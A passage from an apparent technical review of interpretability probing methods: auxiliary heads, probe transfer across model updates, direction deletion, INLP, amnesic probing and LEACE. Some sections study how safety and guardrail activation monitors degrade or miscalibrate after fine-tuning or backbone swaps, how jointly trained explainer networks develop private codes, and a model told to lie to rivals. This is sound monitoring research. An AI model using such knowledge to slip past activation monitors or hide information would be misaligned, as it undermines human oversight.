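A second control shuffled the targets across training examples, which made them unrelated to the input but left the network, data and optimiser unchanged. In a version with two quantities, their $R^2$ fell to −0.040, while a probe still recovered the distractor with an $R^2$ of 0.395. The encoder was still working, so the improvement had come from the correct targets rather than from adding another head.

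The action can be another side path in world models for planning, which predict the next representation from the current one and an action. A head that recovers the action from the predicted change may succeed only because the predictor has copied the action into its output. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore discards such heads after training and fits two new probes, one on predicted changes and one on changes between real observations, then tests each probe on both kinds of change. In some models, the probe fitted on predicted changes recovered the action easily from those changes but failed on real ones.

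Sharing a head can discourage such private codes. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) applies the same linear heads to the encoder's output and the predictor's, so both have to represent the quantities in the same form. The head's depth also matters. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) keeps its world model's auxiliary head shallow because slightly deeper heads made the main model "lazy", presumably by doing more of the computation themselves.

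### A statistic that next-token training left out

Ordinary training can ignore information that the network is able to represent. In another of Vakalis's environments, each episode had its own coefficient $\theta_4$, which determined how strongly one frame resembled the next. Simplified to one number per frame,

$$x_{t+1} = \theta_4 x_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[x_t x_{t+1}] = \theta_4\,\mathbb{E}[x_t^2].$$

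No single frame reveals $\theta_4$, but a ridge regression on products of successive frames predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.81.

Neither linear nor nonlinear probes could recover $\theta_4$ from any state tested in five models trained only to predict the next token. One of these models retained the current frame almost perfectly but did not accumulate the statistic. Using $\theta_4$ optimally would have lowered the total loss by only about 0.3%, so there was very little training pressure to learn it.

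Adding a head that predicted $\theta_4$, with the same architecture and number of training steps, raised a separate probe's held-out $R^2$ to 0.78 in one run. In a second run the head memorised the training episodes, and the probe scored −0.015. Raising the head's weight tenfold brought that run to 0.73. So the network could represent $\theta_4$, but the evidence is exploratory and comes from one environment and two runs with the head. The second run also shows why a head's training loss is a poor measure of what the head has taught the network to represent.

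### A head that always answered "absent"

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) used auxiliary heads to make written explanations of activations easier to check. A verbaliser network describes an activation in words, and a reconstructor network tries to rebuild the activation from the description. A good reconstruction is supposed to show that the description is faithful.

When Dingeto trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor together, they developed private codes. For a story about Mia in a forest with a compass, the verbaliser described her at a market with a mirror, and the reconstruction depended on both false words. For the details where such codes appeared, the jointly trained reconstructor depended on 53% to 89% of the stated words, compared with 8% to 23% for a separately trained one. An encoder and its auxiliary head could adapt to each other in the same way, so Dingeto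 measured decodability only with newly fitted probes.

The RECAP method adds linear heads to the language model itself. In small models trained on template stories, adding the heads let new probes read the chosen details perfectly and raised the language-modelling loss by only 0.001 nats (the natural-log unit of loss). The heads could not predict details that appeared only after the probed position, as expected if they had no hidden access to the answers.

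Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M with heads that predicted which of a set of content words had occurred in the preceding stretch of text. With a set of 512 words, the head reached a low loss by predicting "absent" every time, and a fresh probe could decode nothing that wasn't decodable before.

A worked example shows why this pays. If a word occurs in 1% of passages, always giving it a probability of 1% is correct on average and costs

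$$-0.01\ln 0.01 - 0.99\ln 0.99 \approx 0.056$$

nats per word, compared with 0.693 for a fifty-fifty guess. Little loss remains to push the encoder towards telling the passages apart. If each positive example counts a hundred times, the best constant answer is close to 50% and costs about 1.38, so a head has much more to gain from detecting the word.

Dingeto's repair used this kind of weighting. In the models with heads, fresh probes had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 for all 512 words, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in models without heads. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. With 64 words, the probes did equally well, and the loss rose by 0.010 nats, which was indistinguishable from zero.

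The words became harder to decode after the heads were removed. Dingeto continued training the 64-word model on language modelling alone and fitted new probes at each checkpoint. The average AUROC for the more common half of the words fell from 0.983 to 0.827 within 250 steps and to 0.789 after 2,000, close to the 0.770 of a model that never had heads. Applying the head loss at every tenth step kept the average at 0.849. The language-modelling loss evidently did little to keep the words decodable at that layer. Exchanging activations at that layer also barely changed the model's behaviour, so the heads had made the words decodable without making the network depend on them.

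### Pulling activations towards their reconstruction

Dingeto also tried training the language model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions. This had the opposite effect. At every strength tested, the chosen details became unreadable, while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not change. Newly fitted probes also lost accuracy.

A linear version shows the mechanism. Let the reconstruction be $Ph$, a projection of $h$ onto a smaller subspace. The added loss is

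$$\lambda\|h - Ph\|^2 = \lambda\|(I-P)h\|^2.$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the part of $h$ outside the subspace by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$ if nothing opposes it. With $2\eta\lambda = 0.01$, only 0.004% of that part remains after 1,000 steps. The loss falls because the activation has become easier to reconstruct, much as a self-supervised network can collapse in a way that makes its targets predictable. Perplexity can stay the same because the model can still use attention at later tokens to look up the original words.

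The failure of new linear probes supports the claim that the details are no longer linearly readable from that activation, which is weaker than Dingeto's conclusion that the information is gone. A nonlinear probe might still find the details, and a penalised linear probe can miss a signal that has become very faint.

### Telling moved information from lost information

A probe can also fail when the information is intact. In the story models, probes that had worked well fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Probes fitted to one model also performed at chance on models trained from different random seeds.

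Dingeto repaired them with an affine map. The procedure runs the same inputs through both versions of the network, giving old activations $h_i$ and new ones $h_i'$, and chooses $A$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \|A h_i' + b - h_i\|^2.$$

With about 7,000 pairs of activations and no labels, the map restored the frozen probes to their original performance in all nine cases. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance. Nearly full recovery required a non-rotational correction of rank 16 to 64.

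If the frozen probe is $w^\top h + c$, its output after realignment is

$$w^\top(Ah' + b) + c = (A^\top w)^\top h' + (w^\top b + c).$$

Applying the old linear probe after an affine realignment map amounts to applying another linear probe to the new activations $h'$. The map uses only $h'$, so it can't add information that $h'$ lacks, and success on held-out inputs shows that the property is still linearly readable. A failed realignment is less informative because the change may not have been affine, so the next step is to fit a new probe with labels.

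| Frozen probe | After realignment | New probe | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Works | The directions the probe uses have hardly changed |
| Fails | Works | Works | The property moved, and an affine map captures the move |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The property is readable, but the map missed the change |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The property is no longer linearly readable, or the new probe had too little data |

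The third pattern can arise without any movement if training puts the property somewhere other than where the researcher expected it. *RST* (2026) reports ten runs of variational autoencoders, networks that compress inputs and rebuild them, with auxiliary heads for the labels. The heads could predict the labels from the compressed code, but a readout fixed in advance could not.

Larger models mostly show the second pattern. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze safety probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and then updated the models. Storing the weights at lower precision lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of 840 cases. Fine-tuning with small added matrices (LoRA) did so in 43%. In a check of 42 cases, refitting the probes with labels recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

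In a separate test, realignment without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the lenient criterion of recovering at least half of the lost AUROC. But for the most fragile probes, which detected personal information, realignment restored AUROC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes perform much worse, so correct pairing was essential.

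Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared frozen and refitted probes during post-training, the stages that follow a language model's initial training. The probes read which task a prompt had assigned to which entity. The frozen probe's accuracy changed differently from that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint, so the frozen probe alone would have been misleading about what was still readable. When refitting recovers only part of a loss in accuracy, it does not show whether the rest is due to missing information or to the property becoming harder for a linear probe to learn from the available examples.

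### Rotation in distilled models

A frozen probe can still work after a large change in the representation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested probes that detect harmful requests. The probes were trained on four base models and applied unchanged to distilled versions, which had been fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 30.5° to 35.1°. On XSTest, the prompt set used to train the probes, AUROC for held-out types of prompt changed by only −0.011 to +0.010, and on an independent set it changed by −0.015 to +0.042.

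An angle of 30° is small in such large spaces, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. If the two classes form equal round Gaussian clouds, a probe that is off by an angle $\theta$ keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the distance between them. For 30° this is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. The actual probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, more than expected from their angles, possibly because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights and had no effect on the score.

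Directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts. The angle also poorly predicted how much AUROC changed.

These results seem to conflict with Duan's finding that harmfulness probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 36% of cases, even counting the harmless precision changes. The studies used different models, prompts and training procedures. Duan also probed only the last token, while the distillation study averaged over the last eight. No experiment isolates which difference matters, so whether a probe still works after an update has to be measured on the updated model.

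AUROC is not enough for that measurement if the probe has a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across 18 comparisons, but in one of them the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If scores are normally distributed, adding 1.3 standard deviations to every score is enough to cause this rise. It would not change AUROC, which depends only on how harmful and harmless prompts rank against each other.

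Realignment often did not fix the threshold. A map fitted by ridge regression preserved AUROC, but the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, compared with 13 of the 27 for a rotation-based map. Rescoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model and resetting the threshold, without any new labels, brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

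## Deleting a probe's direction without deleting the information

Refitting a probe after an update shows whether a property is still readable, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers often delete the direction that the probe reads and check whether the network performs worse. This test is valid only if deleting the direction also removes the information about the property, which it often doesn't.

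### Readable properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed why a probe's ability to read a property is weak evidence that the model uses it. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these encoders only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences with up to 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of encoder trained on an equal number of unfiltered pairs and 50% for chance. The automatic tense filter matched the probe's labels about 89% of the time, so the filtered pairs probably still included some present-tense sentences.

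Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When the encoders started from random word vectors, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. In a synthetic task, the encoders only had to compare the first letters of two strings, and half the strings contained an irrelevant "c" at a random position. A probe detected the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller encoders.

### Deleting one direction

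*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) examined the deletion test on networks with four layers and 128 coordinates per layer, including transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention. At every position in a sequence, the network had to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd (parity), the current order of three shuffled objects (permutations), or the number of open brackets (bracket depth).

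If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the deletion replaces each representation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

After its direction is deleted, the original probe gives the same output for every input. But when Jiang fitted new probes to the altered activations, their accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 runs. For bracket depth in the transformer's first layer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion. For parity in Mamba's last layer, it went from 0.987 to 0.988.

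The deletion's effect on the networks themselves varied by task. On bracket depth, they lost close to a third of their task accuracy. On parity and permutations they lost at most 4.9%, although an appendix lists losses of 19% and 32% for two of the networks on parity. The usual interpretation would be that the networks need the bracket count but not the parity.

Jiang shows why neither conclusion follows with a two-coordinate example. Suppose the representation $h = (y, y)$ contains a yes-or-no property $y$ twice, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read $y$ perfectly. If the rest of the network reads the first coordinate, its performance collapses even though $y$ is still there. If it reads the second, its performance doesn't change even though the network depends entirely on $y$.

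A large loss is still evidence that the network uses the deleted direction, especially since deleting random directions with similar variance causes almost no loss in Jiang's networks. It is more informative than a loss near zero, but it doesn't show that the task is impossible without the property or that the direction carries only that property.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, encountered the second problem with a language model playing a game in which it should tell allies a secret bit and lie to rivals. Deleting a probe's direction did not change the model's behaviour, but a new probe still recovered the bit with an AUROC of 1.000, so Jayabahu drew no conclusion about whether the model used the bit.

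The effect of a single deletion also depends heavily on the layer. In a pretrained Pythia-160M that Jiang fine-tuned to count brackets, the probe was most accurate at the last of 12 layers, but deletion did the most damage four layers earlier. The probe and the deletion also have to act on the same activations. Mamba's code returns a block's output separately from the running total it is added to, so a researcher can easily probe one and alter the other.

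### Directions from standardised features

The two-coordinate example assumes that the probe puts all its weight on one copy. A probe with a penalty on its weights would split the weight equally between two identical copies, and deleting its direction would remove both. If the copies differ in size, a common preprocessing step can prevent the deletion from removing both.

Researchers often standardise the coordinates before fitting a probe. To apply the probe to the original activations, they divide each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation:

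$$w_h = w_z \oslash \sigma,$$

where $\oslash$ means division coordinate by coordinate. This reproduces the probe's scores exactly, up to a constant. But it gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary, so the resulting direction may be a poor one to delete.

Take $h = (y,\; 0.01y)$, with $y$ equal to +1 or −1. After standardisation the two coordinates are identical, and a penalised probe weights them equally. In the original coordinates its direction is proportional to $(1, 100)$. Deleting that direction gives approximately

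$$h' = (0.9998y,\; -0.01y).$$

The old probe is useless because its two terms cancel, but the large copy of $y$ has hardly changed. A network that uses the first coordinate would therefore be almost unaffected.

A simple check is to divide the variance along the probe's direction by the variance along random directions. In most of Jiang's cases, this ratio was in the tens. In Mamba-130M, a pretrained model fine-tuned on parity, it averaged no more than one, so the 0.02% loss from deleting the probe's direction was meaningless. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the ratio is below three.

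### Deleting until no linear probe works

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out* to remove information such as gender from text representations, goes further:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weight matrix $W$, to predict the property.
2. Project every representation onto the nullspace of $W$, the set of vectors that $W$ maps to zero. The projection is $P = I - W^\top (WW^\top)^{+} W$, where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse.
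3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations and delete its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always giving the most common answer.

This can take many directions, and deleting many directions does damage whatever they contain. A random set of $k$ directions out of $d$ holds on average $k/d$ of a vector's squared length, so deleting 100 random directions out of 128 removes about 78% of it. The damage is therefore informative only when compared with the damage from deleting an equally large random set.

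The table gives Jiang's averages over four runs. Loss is the drop in task accuracy divided by the original accuracy's margin over chance, so a loss of 1 means the network's accuracy fell to chance.

| Network and task | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, parity | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
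| Small transformer, permutations | 96 | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Small transformer, brackets | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 140 | 0.54 (0.50) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 255 | 0.64 (0.50) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 256 | 0.42 (0.09) | 0.92 | 0.42 |

On parity, this reverses the earlier conclusion. The two pretrained models had lost 3.6% and 0.02% after one direction was deleted, but they lost 71% and 89% after INLP. The bracket results are harder to interpret because deleting random sets of directions also did a lot of damage. With only 32 directions deleted, the small transformer's loss on brackets was 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

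The setup gives an independent reason to believe the reversal. The probe reads parity, which is also the answer the network has to give, and the layers tested were the last or close to it. The output must depend on the parity information in those layers, so the near-zero results from single deletions were wrong. A large loss after INLP was also predictable, because a linear output layer can't read what no linear probe can. The experiment is a good check on the two methods, but it is weaker evidence about whether networks use what probes find in early layers.

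The sizes of the losses are also uncertain. The pretrained results varied between runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19, and INLP brought the probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 runs across both tasks. Jiang treats the losses as a lower bound on what complete erasure would cause, but they could equally overstate the role of parity if the deleted directions also held other information the network needed.

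### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had already measured a network's performance after INLP, a method they called amnesic probing. They applied it to the final layer of BERT, whose representations have 768 coordinates. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information lowered the accuracy of BERT's word predictions from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 56.5%.

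Removing other properties barely affected the task, even when a probe could detect them accurately. A probe could tell where phrases began with 85.1% accuracy, but removing this information changed word prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, probe accuracy and the damage from removal had a rank correlation of about 0.09, though six points are too few to rule out a real relationship. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so these figures mostly show what information it needs to copy a word. When the experimenters hid the word, removing the information about phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

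Probes sometimes find information that a network uses, as in Othello-GPT. Belinkov contrasts these results with a 2018 study in which researchers used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations, and the model's subject-verb agreement improved.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the BERT experiment, and INLP failed the comparison with random directions for two of three properties. The paper also tested two methods that are more precise than INLP. The table shows word-prediction accuracy in percent after deleting the property's directions and after deleting the same number of random ones.

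| Method | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

INLP used 765 projections to remove fine-grained part of speech from BERT's representations, almost as many as the representations have coordinates, so little was left of them to compare. Mean projection deletes one direction per category, from the average of all other categories to the average of that one. It needed 45 directions for the same property, as did LEACE.

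*LEACE* (2023) derives a formula for the smallest change that removes all linear information about a property. For a yes-or-no property, let $d$ be the difference between the averages of the two classes, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. The formula then reduces to

$$h' = h - d\,\frac{d^\top \Sigma^{+}(h - \mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{+} d}.$$

The fraction measures the property along the direction that an unpenalised least-squares probe would use. The subtraction is along $d$, the direction in which the classes differ. Ordinary deletion can leave the property behind because it uses the probe's direction for both steps. In the example with $h = (y, 0.01y)$, $d$ is proportional to $(1, 0.01)$, and a single LEACE step removes $y$ completely. LEACE would also need to delete only one direction for parity, whereas Jiang's INLP runs on the pretrained models deleted 140 and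 255 on average.

After LEACE, both classes have the same average, so no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the two classes better than chance, so AUROC may stay above 0.5.

### Features that go with the property

As with the probes for evaluation awareness, finding that deleting the probe's direction has a larger effect than deleting random directions doesn't rule out a confound, because the deletion may also remove features that merely correlate with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use such features even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy.

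Suppose that one coordinate $m$ holds what the task needs, another coordinate $p$ holds the property, and the network reads only $m$. Because the two correlate in the training data, the probe's direction is slanted, say $(0.6, 0.8)$. Deleting it turns the first coordinate into

$$m' = m - 0.6\,(0.6m + 0.8p) = 0.64m - 0.48p.$$

The network now depends on a property it previously ignored. For an input with $m = 1$ and $p = 2$, the first coordinate changes sign. A researcher would see accuracy fall and wrongly conclude that the network had been using $p$.

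Kumar and colleagues produced this error with real text. They trained a classifier to detect contradictions between sentences, using examples that either all contained negation words or all lacked them, so that it would not rely on those words. They then used INLP to remove negation. Whenever negation correlated with contradiction in the data used for INLP, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. They recommend testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the property, whose performance should stay the same.

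More precise methods reduce this problem but cannot eliminate it. If $m$ itself helps predict the property, no method can make the property linearly unreadable without changing $m$. Elazar and colleagues tried to check for such damage by giving BERT the correct labels for the deleted property and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had probably removed other information too. Even full recovery would show only that the labels can make up for any damage.

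Erasure can also be incomplete within a category. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be unreadable across a whole dataset of professions but still readable among nurses. This happens if gender shifts the representation one way for nurses and the opposite way for another profession, so the shifts cancel overall. To address this, they train each INLP classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

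### What linear erasure leaves behind

INLP and LEACE remove only what a linear probe can read. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word vectors until a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. A model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use the information that remains, just as a nonlinear probe could read "country" from the text classifier described earlier.

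Later layers can also make a property linearly readable again. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on subsequent layers came within 5.7 to 12.7 points of their usual accuracy. BERT may have recovered the part of speech from nonlinear traces or worked it out again from the word itself. So a model's performance can stay the same after a property is removed from an early layer, even if the model relies heavily on that property later. Nonlinear removal is not yet a reliable alternative. Jiang cites a method that blocked one kind of nonlinear probe but not another.

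One of Jiang's own runs remains unexplained. In a small Mamba network trained on parity, INLP needed only 23 directions to bring a new probe down to 0.514, yet the network's accuracy did not fall. This was the last layer, normally followed only by a normalisation step and the output layer, so a nonlinear code is a less natural explanation than it would be in an early layer. If the output layer is linear, either the normalisation made a nonlinear code readable or the new probe missed a linear signal that the network could still use.
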